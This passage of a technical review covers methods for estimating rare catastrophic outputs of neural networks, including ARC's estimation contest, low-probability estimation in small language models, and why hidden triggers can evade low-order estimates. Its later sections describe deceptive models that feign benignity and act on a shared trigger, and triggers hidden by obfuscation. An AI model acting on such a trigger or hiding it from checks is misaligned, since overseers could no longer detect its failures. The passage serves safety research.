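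So far, Wu and colleagues have tested training with covariance propagation only on a small example without rare events. They trained a student network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using covariance propagation to estimate the difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly average out, while the errors of a truncated estimate can repeatedly move the weights in the same wrong direction. Another is that the guarantees apply to random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

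### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even for random networks, the method is weak at depth and could be improved. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to find better algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center invited any method, including sampling, but expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

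Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd multiplied each program's mean squared error by the fraction of the computing budget it used, with a lower limit on that fraction so that inaccurate programs could not win just by using very little compute. The sizes and budgets in the table come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

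| Round | Width n | Layers L | L/n | Budget per network (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times. If the error scales as (L/n)ᴷ, as conjectured, then with K = 3 it should be about 500 times larger in Phase 1's networks than in the four-layer networks of the rare-event test.

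AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help cumulant propagation compete. The Phase 2 networks have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had beaten sampling.

Contestants' reports give more detail, though they aren't a representative sample of the entries. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that jamesrahenry later updated, cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than his, almost all without a published explanation. The figures below are public scores, but prizes depend on a separate run on networks that contestants had not seen.

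In a comparison across widths and depths, jamesrahenry found that propagation fell behind sampling before 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 or more layers at width 1,024. The two were about even at Phase 1's width and depth. However, that comparison gave sampling only twice as many runs as the network's width, or 512 at width 256. The contest's budget allowed 65,000 runs, which cuts sampling's error by another factor of 127. Propagation can use extra computation only by tracking more information, and this helps less in such deep networks.

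The table shows approximate errors at Phase 1's size, from slightly different sets of test networks. The sampling benchmark comes from the grader's run, as reported by skye_nygaard (2026), and the other values come from jamesrahenry's survey or are derived from its figures.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation, K = 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cumulant propagation, K = 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
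| Team Puffi's modified propagation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling with the full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best published method, a form of structured sampling | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Top public entry, method unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Structured sampling replaces independent random inputs with a set spread evenly over all directions, usually pairing each input with its opposite so that some errors cancel. Many contestants also skipped neurons that were almost never active, which freed compute for more runs.

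Team Puffi, a group of contestants, improved propagation by changing the projection. Their method tracks cumulants up to the third order and rebuilds an approximate fourth-order part at each layer from at most four patterns, using coefficients fitted on other random networks. On 30 test networks, its error was 77% lower than K = 3's and 48% lower than K = 4's, and it used about 1/200 of the computation of K = 4. The choice of which cumulant information to keep can therefore matter more than the order of truncation.

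Team Puffi also found that the error grew roughly as depth to the power 2.7 with K = 3 and 4.1 with K = 4, close to the conjectured third and fourth powers. With the modified projection, the exponent was 2.2, but the error was still about eight times that of a good structured-sampling method on the same networks.

Contestants got better results by combining propagation with sampling. Team Puffi ran propagation only to the ninth layer, where it is still accurate, and compared its averages with the sampled ones. The team then carried the difference forward to correct the final sampled average, which reduced the error by 18%. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) weighted a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%, and reported a 25% improvement over its baseline while using less than a tenth of the budget. This gain is plausible because, if the two errors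 are uncorrelated and sampling has three times the mean squared error of propagation, those weights are optimal and reduce the mean squared error to 25% below that of propagation alone.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant's post on AIcrowd's forum gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. The contest measured average outputs, which plain sampling can estimate well with 65,000 runs. The same number of runs would usually miss an event with a probability of one in a million, so a contest scored on the rare-event test could have had a different outcome.

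### Can calculation always match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center hopes that similar methods exist far beyond random MLPs. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) calls this hope the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that some "mechanistic" estimator can do at least as well as sampling for any computation with random inputs, although estimates for a trained network may also require information about how training shaped it. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Center uses it for methods that never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

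For example, suppose someone wants to average a function over all numbers up to 2³⁰, where the function is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd count. A sampler checks m numbers and assumes that the rest have the same average. A mechanistic estimator can start at zero, assuming that the two cases balance, and then add only the contributions of the m numbers it has checked. Cumulant propagation similarly starts from a Gaussian and adds the departures it can calculate.

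*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the principle in other random problems. It reports methods that are competitive with sampling on several of them, including estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

A stronger conjecture says that a mechanistic estimator can always be faster than sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and the proof checker Lean verified. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up parts of the problem, which makes the version about actual computing time very likely false too. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only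 that a mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling. But the researchers had hoped to use strict improvement over sampling as a formal objective for AI systems to optimise when searching for mechanistic estimators, and they no longer prioritise that approach.

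## Fitting a distribution to a language model's activations

A trained network's activations need not be close to Gaussian, unlike those of a wide random network. Wu and Hilton encountered this problem in small trained language models before the work on random networks. They posted their results in October 2024 and presented them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

They first tried covariance propagation, according to Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis that retells the experiments. It did badly because the activations were "highly non-Gaussian", especially when the inputs could take only a few values. They turned instead to activation extrapolation, which runs the model on random inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or logits it sees, and reads the rare event's probability off the fitted tail.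 (A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. In these experiments the token with the highest logit always wins.)

### The test

The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their training data was web text and Python code. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and nearly every token was drawn at random, independently of the others. The eight input distributions were:

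- random hexadecimal digits
- capitalised fragments of code
- Python tokens ending in a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:"
- English words
- Spanish words
- a pattern of the form "A for American R for Return …", ending in a random letter and "for"

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, or 6,144 probabilities in all. In the budgeted 2¹⁶ runs, even the most common of these tokens would have the highest logit less than once on average.

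The "true" probabilities are uncertain. Parulekar and Liu point out that even in 2³² runs, a model outputs a token with probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times, so the token's measured probability is typically off by 48%. This error matters little here because the methods are often off by far more.

### A Gaussian for one number

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, uses the target token's logit minus the highest logit. This difference is zero when the target token has the highest logit and negative otherwise. The method estimates the difference's mean μ and standard deviation σ from samples, then calculates the probability that a Gaussian with those values is at least zero. This is truncation at K = 2, applied to a single variable.

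A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by at least 4.3 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁵ and by at least 6.0 with probability 10⁻⁹. All the target tokens would therefore have to fall within a range 1.7 standard deviations wide, where the probabilities depend heavily on the shape of the tail. For example, the sum of ten waiting times exceeds its mean by five standard deviations 450 times as often as a Gaussian variable does. Sampling error matters much less, since with 65,536 samples from a true Gaussian, the error in μ/σ would change the estimate at five standard deviations by only about 7%.

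Wu and Hilton gave the method some help by using the formula

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and choosing a, b, c and ε to fit the true probabilities as well as possible. With a² = 1/2 and the other three at zero, this is the Gaussian tail apart from a slowly varying factor. A smaller a gives a fatter tail.

### Recombining two halves of the activations

The other extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. In his talk, Hilton said that the Gaussian body of the distribution did not capture its tails, and that the useful part of the attempt turned out to be splitting the activations in two. The method works as follows:

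1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the 512 activations just before the final matrix that turns them into logits.
2. Shift and rescale these activations so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target token win, and call its direction d.
4. Split each whitened activation vector into a, its part along d, and b, everything else.
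5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and report the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

With n = 2¹⁶ this gives 2³² synthetic samples, as many as Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's and count how many fall inside instead of checking every sample.

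Suppose the target occurs only when a and b both fall in rare regions, each reached once in 30,000 inputs. Among 65,536 samples, about two values of a and two of b fall in these regions, probably on different inputs. Pairing every a with every b gives about four combinations that produce the target out of 4.3 billion, so the estimated probability is about 10⁻⁹.

That estimate is right if a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. The method keeps the shape of each variable's distribution, including any skewness or heavy tails in the samples, but drops every joint cumulant above the covariance. When b is one-dimensional, one of these is E[a²b²] − E[a²]E[b²], which is positive when large values of a and b tend to occur together. In the example, if the two rare conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 30,000, and the estimate would be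 30,000 times too low. If they never occurred together, the true probability would be zero.

So this is also a truncation, but it selects cumulants by the variables they combine, not by their order. Wu and Hilton also tried replacing the samples of one part with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The Gaussian can give a nonzero estimate even when no combination makes the target win, but Wu reports it performed worse.

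### Searching for inputs that produce the token

The competing methods used importance sampling. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x, and q(x) is its probability under some other distribution, then

Pr[target wins], with x drawn from p, = E[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(target wins)], with x drawn from q.

Here 1(target wins) is 1 if the target wins and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because averaging under q multiplies each term by q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator. It requires only that q give nonzero probability to every input that produces the target.

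For instance, suppose the model produces the target only if two particular tokens appear in the input, each with probability one in 30,000. A sampler could raise each probability to one half. A quarter of the sampled inputs would then produce the target, and each of these would have a weight of (1/30,000)² ÷ (1/4), or 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. Counting the other inputs as zero, the average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is the true probability.

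Finding a good sampling distribution q is difficult. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It multiplies the token's probability under the original distribution by e^(score/T), where the score is this estimate and T controls how strongly the scores count, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is Cramér's exponential tilting applied to tokens. Since the scores and q depend on each other, the method alternates between updating the two.

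This method can miss a target that gets the highest logit only when, say, the last two tokens match, because it treats tokens separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling instead multiplies the probability of a whole input by e^(logit/T), where the logit is the target's. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each replacement by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs with the right frequencies in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

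### A score that notices small probabilities

Squared error would have been a poor way to compare these methods because it can favor an estimate that is wrong by a much larger factor. Suppose one token has a true probability of 10⁻⁹ and an estimate of 10⁻⁶, and another has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ and an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The first estimate is a thousand times too high and the second is 20% too high, but their squared errors are about 10⁻¹² and 4 × 10⁻¹², so the first gets the better score.

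Wu and Hilton's ratio-based penalty, the Itakura–Saito loss, is 5.9 for the first estimate and 0.016 for the second. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster unsure of the true probability minimizes expected loss by reporting the average of the values it might take.

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first passed each method's estimates x through a correction, axᶜ + b, where the b term replaces a zero with a small positive number. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss, and scored each token using a correction fitted to the other 255.

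### Importance sampling came first

Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. The Gaussian method was barely better than the best constant estimate, which gives every token the same probability. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that constant would be about one in a million, with an average loss of about 2.4.

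The token-by-token sampler did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied a lot between input distributions, but the ranking was the same on the four distributions that Wu and Hilton had set aside until their methods were final. It was also the same when they scored the methods by squared error in log probability.

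The Gaussian method did little better than a constant, even though the adjustable a would have corrected for tails that were fatter than a Gaussian's by a similar amount for every token. This suggests that μ/σ carries little information about which of these tokens are rarer.

### Scoring without the corrections

The corrections need the true probabilities of many similar events, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison without the corrections in 2026, using the same models, input distributions and true probabilities. They didn't rerun the Gaussian method. They also fixed a bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.

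The table shows average losses under one version of their penalty, which treats over- and underestimates about equally. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction has a loss of about 3, a factor of 100 about 16, and a factor of 1,000 about 59. An estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
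|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Parulekar and Liu's method | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Without the corrections, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beats both importance sampling methods, which often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no input that produced them. The original ranking therefore depends on replacing those zeros with a number fitted to known answers. The size of the gap depends on the penalty chosen for a zero.

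The decomposition's raw estimates are still poor. Parulekar and Liu found that they were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Under a penalty almost identical to the Itakura–Saito loss, the method scored between 4.7 and 6.2 on six of the eight distributions for the one-layer model. Estimates that were always 300 to 1,300 times too high would score about the same. The method's best score for any model and distribution was 3.1, so always answering "one in a million" would probably have done better, although choosing that constant requires knowing the range of the answers. The method beat a constant in the original experiment because its estimates ranked the tokens usefully, and the correction then lowered the estimates to the right level.

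### How heavy the tails are

Parulekar and Liu's own method also fits a distribution to the whitened activations. It then uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which Bouchet and colleagues applied to atmospheric jets, to calculate how often the target would win under that distribution. This let them test how changing the fitted tail affected the result.

They modelled each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian near its centre but has a density that falls only as a power of x, set by a parameter ν. Moments of order ν and above don't exist, so cumulants can't fully describe such a distribution. As ν grows, the distribution approaches a Gaussian. The table shows the results for 12 target tokens on the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs.

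| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

This is the most direct evidence that a Gaussian can miss a trained language model's tail. But the heavier-tailed distributions may have done better partly because they were wider overall. The published algorithm fixes their scale, so the one with ν = 3 has three times the variance of the Gaussian. The choice of tail also made much less difference for the two other input distributions in this test, English words and Python tokens ending in a colon.

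The Student-t model treats the coordinates as independent, much as Quadratic Logit Decomposition treats its two parts. When Parulekar and Liu let the coordinates share a tail, so that they tended to be extreme together, the one bad estimate at ν = 5 disappeared. This is weak evidence that the neglected dependence matters, since it comes from a single token.

### How far the Gaussian result reaches

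The failure of Gaussian Logit Difference doesn't by itself show that the activations are non-Gaussian. Even if every logit were exactly Gaussian, the highest of the 48,262 logits and the difference that the method models would not be. The evidence about the activations comes from the hexadecimal test and from Wu's remarks on failed attempts at covariance propagation and a Gaussian decomposition. The thesis gives no figures for those attempts. Neither set of experiments tested a third or fourth cumulant, although the third cumulant did help in random networks.

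The setting is also far from real use. The models had at most four layers, while modern ones can have more than a hundred, and Parulekar and Liu note that nobody has tested whether the same errors appear at that scale. The prompts were strings of independent tokens, unlike real prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* concedes that a developer worried about one particular token could block it. A dangerous plan, however, would unfold over many tokens.

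Newer methods for larger models and longer outputs mostly rely on sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activations only to decide which partly written answers to continue. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* covers ten open-weight models but claims accuracy only for probabilities large enough to check by direct sampling.

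### Why the researchers still want extrapolation

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, called the original experiment a negative result for the center's methods. Wu's thesis describes the baselines that the decomposition beat as "quite weak". The importance sampling methods could probably be better too. The center says it left out more advanced versions because it was more interested in extrapolation.

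The main argument for activation extrapolation is that it never needs an input that causes the failure, whereas importance sampling returns zero when no search can find one, as with SHA-256. Activation extrapolation also needs only random inputs and their activations, so it works for any distribution we can sample from, while importance sampling needs to know how likely each input is.

The difference between importance sampling and extrapolation also matters for training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is in effect adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause the failure and train on them. Developers already do this, and it fails on the same hidden triggers as importance sampling. Training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate would be new, but only as good as the estimate. If the fitted distribution leaves out the dependence that makes a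 failure likely, training could lower the estimate without making the failure rarer.

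## Failures that need many conditions at once

Wu and Hilton's tests each concerned a single token. A real catastrophe would probably need many things to happen together. For instance, the model might have to recognise an opportunity, form a harmful plan, carry out each step and avoid detection. The argument that truncation could hide such a failure goes as follows:

1. Methods such as cumulant propagation limit the average error of an estimate, not its relative error on a rare event.
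2. The failure happens only when many conditions inside the network hold at once.
3. Training can tie these conditions to a common trigger, a single rare circumstance that switches them all on. The resulting dependence doesn't shrink at higher orders.
4. A low-order estimate can therefore be nearly the same for a safe network and a dangerous one.

### Twenty conditions and one trigger

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which the catastrophe detector flags an action only if the action's numerical summary is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If the conditions are independent and each holds for 1% of inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so the network is safe for any practical purpose.

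If a trigger that appears in one input in a million switches on all 20 conditions, the probability of a catastrophe rises to about 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times higher than without the trigger. Each condition still holds for exactly 1% of inputs overall if it is slightly rarer on all other inputs, where the conditions remain independent.

The pairwise correlations barely change. Two given conditions hold together on 1.0098 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the safe network, so their correlation is about 10⁻⁴. A correlation estimated from N samples is typically off by about 1/√N, so detecting this one takes about 10⁸ runs. Counting catastrophes would take far fewer, because the trigger turns up about once in a million runs. No analysis of samples without the trigger can reveal the dependence, because the conditions are independent on those inputs.

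The higher-order cumulants are about as large as the covariances. Let T be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let q be the probability of each condition without the trigger. Once T is known, the conditions are independent, so all the dependence between them comes from T. The joint cumulant of any r different conditions is

(1 − q)ʳ κᵣ(T),

where κᵣ(T) is the cumulant of T of order r. This gives 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ for two conditions, 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ for ten and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ for all twenty. In the safe network, all these joint cumulants are zero.

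The probability that all 20 conditions hold is a sum of products of cumulants, with one product for each way of dividing the conditions into groups. The table shows the result of dropping all cumulants above a given order, assuming the rest are known exactly.

| Highest order kept | Estimate for the dangerous network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
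| 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 (exact) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimate for the safe network is 10⁻⁴⁰ at every order. Estimates that use only means and covariances differ by just a factor of five between the two networks.

A dangerous network can even have exactly the same means and covariances as the safe one. Suppose all 20 conditions hold on one input in 10,000, exactly one condition (chosen at random) holds on 19.8% of inputs, and none holds on the rest. Each condition then holds on 1% of inputs and each pair holds together on one input in 10,000, as in the safe network, but the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴.

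Low-order information sets an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, because all 20 conditions can't hold together more often than any five of them do. If some group of five is independent, that probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰. But confirming that five conditions hold together only once in ten billion inputs also requires estimating the probability of a rare event.

### What the guarantees cover

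The claim about average error is correct, because the guarantee Wu and colleagues proved limits only absolute error. That guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so the error can still be large on a few unusual networks, and training deliberately produces unusual networks.

The estimates can still be good without a guarantee. In random networks, cumulant propagation was fairly accurate for probabilities far below those its guarantee covers. The argument works only if trained networks differ from random ones in a way that matters for rare events.

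### Why the conditions might come together

The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by chance. This supports the assumption that a catastrophe needs many conditions, but the number 20 is only illustrative and doesn't come from measuring a network. If a single condition were enough, the problem would reduce to estimating the tail of one variable.

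The same reasoning suggests that the steps of a catastrophic plan could share a trigger. According to the Alignment Research Center, a deceptive system, meaning a malign one that pretends to be benign, would act catastrophically far more often than a benign one because it sometimes decides to. That decision would trigger every step. In a later post, the center says it aims to break a model into pieces that can't conspire. Looking at each neuron separately would fail because deception depends on how the neurons interact.

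Neyman and colleagues give a very small example of a shared cause. Take three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a circuit that computes

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃).

Treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that the output is 1. The true probability is 1/8, because both brackets depend on x₂.

The shared cause can also lie outside the network. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the chance of all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occurred together, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. The weights may contain no information about this correlation, because it comes from what people write.

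### Structure and randomness in trained weights

Random weights tend to cancel the effects of a shared cause, but training can make those effects add up. Suppose a trigger raises 256 activations by 1 each, and a neuron in the next layer sums them with weights of size 1/16. If the weights have random signs, most of the increases cancel and the trigger moves the sum by only about 1. If training has made all the weights positive, the trigger moves the sum by 16.

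Suppose the sum is otherwise a standard Gaussian and the trigger has a probability of one in a billion. With positive weights, the trigger adds about 16ʳ × 10⁻⁹ to the cumulant of order r, which is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ at order 2, 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ at order 4 and 4.3 at order 8. These weights make the sum much like the earlier example of a Gaussian with a rare large value, and the first four cumulants are again almost the same as a Gaussian's.

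Neyman and colleagues studied a two-layer network in which this could happen, with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights, and only the second layer trained. They don't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because for the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. Ordinary training may not produce weights that bad. The Alignment Research Center later claimed more broadly that specific high-order departures from a Gaussian can matter much more in trained networks than in random ones. Gaussian methods performed poorly on small language models, which is consistent with this claim, but those experiments didn't identify which cumulants were responsible.

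For the two-layer network, Neyman and colleagues propose starting from the function the network computes instead of the distribution of its activations. They approximate the final score, before the last activation function, by a high-degree polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's Hermite coefficients give each cumulant of the score as an infinite sum. When they described the method in 2025, they could calculate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had made only partial progress on more efficient methods.

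### What layer-by-layer methods forget

Tracking the right cumulants may still not be enough. The Alignment Research Center calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly because it does not record how the network computed each number.

Its example uses a complicated yes-or-no function h that is "yes" for half of all inputs. The first layer passes on the input x and the value h(x). The second layer recomputes h(x) from x and outputs 1 if the two values agree, which they always do. But a simple description of the first layer's output can't capture how h(x) depends on x, so the method treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If a catastrophe required 20 such agreements, each for a different function, the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million, even though it would always happen.

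A better method would notice that both layers compute the same function and treat its value as a single coin flip. This means modelling all the layers together, which raises another problem. A probability distribution over all of a network's activations can take one of two forms:

- It includes only combinations of activations that some input can produce. The estimate is then exactly right for some distribution of inputs, so it can be above zero only if a catastrophic input exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of N inputs is catastrophic and a 50% chance that none is, and nobody can tell which. A reasonable estimate is 1/(2N), but this kind of distribution would generally have to give zero.
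- It also includes impossible combinations. If the network then checks its own activations for consistency, the estimate will include failures of a check that always passes.

The center therefore suggests that an estimator keep only properties such as moments, even if no probability distribution has them, as long as it has found no specific contradiction. Such unrealisable moments were a sign of a failed closure in chemistry and turbulence, but they might be unavoidable here.

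Deciding what to keep is also difficult. One of the center's proposals describes each layer by a set of features chosen to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of true to modelled probabilities. A "lethality" feature could be essential for predicting catastrophe but nearly useless for describing typical inputs, so this measure gives little reason to include it. In the 20-condition example, ignoring the trigger adds only 0.00008 units of divergence, while the ordinary randomness of the conditions amounts to 1.12 units. A better measure would penalise mistakes about catastrophe more heavily, but how to define it is an open question.

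### Whether a rough estimate would do

The center replies that its estimates don't need to be precise. To tell a deceptive model from a benign one, an estimator only has to detect that the model might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions. It doesn't have to estimate how often a benign model would cause one by accident.

The table above gives this reply some support. Keeping four orders gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻²¹ for the dangerous network, which is far too low but still much higher than the safe network's 10⁻⁴⁰. If the estimates were reliable, that difference would be a clear warning.

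But harmless correlations also raise the estimate. Suppose every pair of conditions in a benign network had a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because all the conditions occur more often in long prompts. An estimate that kept only means and covariances would then be about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, much higher than the 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for the network with the trigger. A developer who compared the two estimates would conclude that the benign network was the more dangerous one. A rough estimate is therefore useful only if it includes the dependence that causes the catastrophe.

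### Advice from training

The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply this information as "advice", hints about which high-order terms to track, updated at each step of training. The advice could be very short. A layer with 512 activations has about 4 × 10³⁵ groups of 20 activations, but naming one of them takes only 118 bits.

The best advice might not mention high-order terms at all. An estimator that knew about the trigger could consider inputs with and without it separately:

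10⁻⁶ × 1 + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × q²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This gives the right answer because the conditions are independent once the trigger is known. The estimator would still need the trigger's frequency, but that involves one rare event instead of 20 linked ones.

Neyman and colleagues' matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well by calculation as by sampling. The estimator receives this explanation as advice. In roughly the time it takes to run the network N times, the estimator must reach a squared error of at most 1/N of the variance of the network's output. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimator must also do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

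In a stronger version, a second process monitors training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, an increase Neyman and colleagues consider small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

Even if the principle is true, an estimate as accurate as sampling may not be useful for a rare event, because sampling is less accurate than always answering zero when the probability is below 1/N. For an event with a probability of one in a billion and a budget of a million runs, the allowed error is about 30 times the probability.

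Neyman and colleagues expect estimators that at least match sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones. Their example is a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs in total, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs. This method depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, so the explanation would have to rule out a common trigger.

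### Finding the structure

Wu and colleagues suggest one way to write such an explanation, based on the mathematician Terence Tao's distinction between structure and randomness. It treats trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. An estimator could then use the explanation for the structured part and methods like cumulant propagation for the random part.

The structured part might be a compressed description of the weights. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the training. The center suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

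This work is at an early stage. The same post says that researchers there don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure could be a "huge red flag". The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for complete explanations. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) reports that even for networks like these, matching sampling without using samples can be surprisingly difficult.

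### Complexity barriers

There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that a general method exists. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems widely believed to have no fast solution.

The Alignment Research Center explains its answer with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". When the variables are set at random, a clause with three different variables is true with probability 7/8. Treating C clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)ᶜ for the whole formula. In one of the center's examples, which has three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67% and the true probability is 62.5%.

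Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe whenever its input makes a particular long formula true. If the formula is random, there may be no way to tell whether any such input exists, but (7/8)ᶜ is still the correct average over formulas of that kind. The center considers this estimate good enough when the formula really is random.

The independence estimate can be far too low if somebody chose the formula on purpose. Suppose a designer picks a secret setting of 100 variables, then writes 1,000 clauses that are all true for it. The independence estimate of the probability that a random setting satisfies every clause is 10⁻⁵⁸. The true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, because the secret setting is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings and makes all 1,000 clauses true at once. Training could likewise select a network with a hidden failure.

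The center's main hope is that whatever process selected the network had the information needed for a better estimate. An estimator could start by treating the weights as random, then update as training changes them. It would only have to use the information that the training process used, not solve every hard problem.

Watching training may be the only way to find a trigger hidden in a network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from its code beyond what it does on the inputs they try. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody could find a trigger by analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way. A record of how training built the trigger might still reveal it.

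### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubts that any of this will produce good estimates of low probabilities, and thinks the task may be impossible. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely ways to reach that ending that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the internet, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

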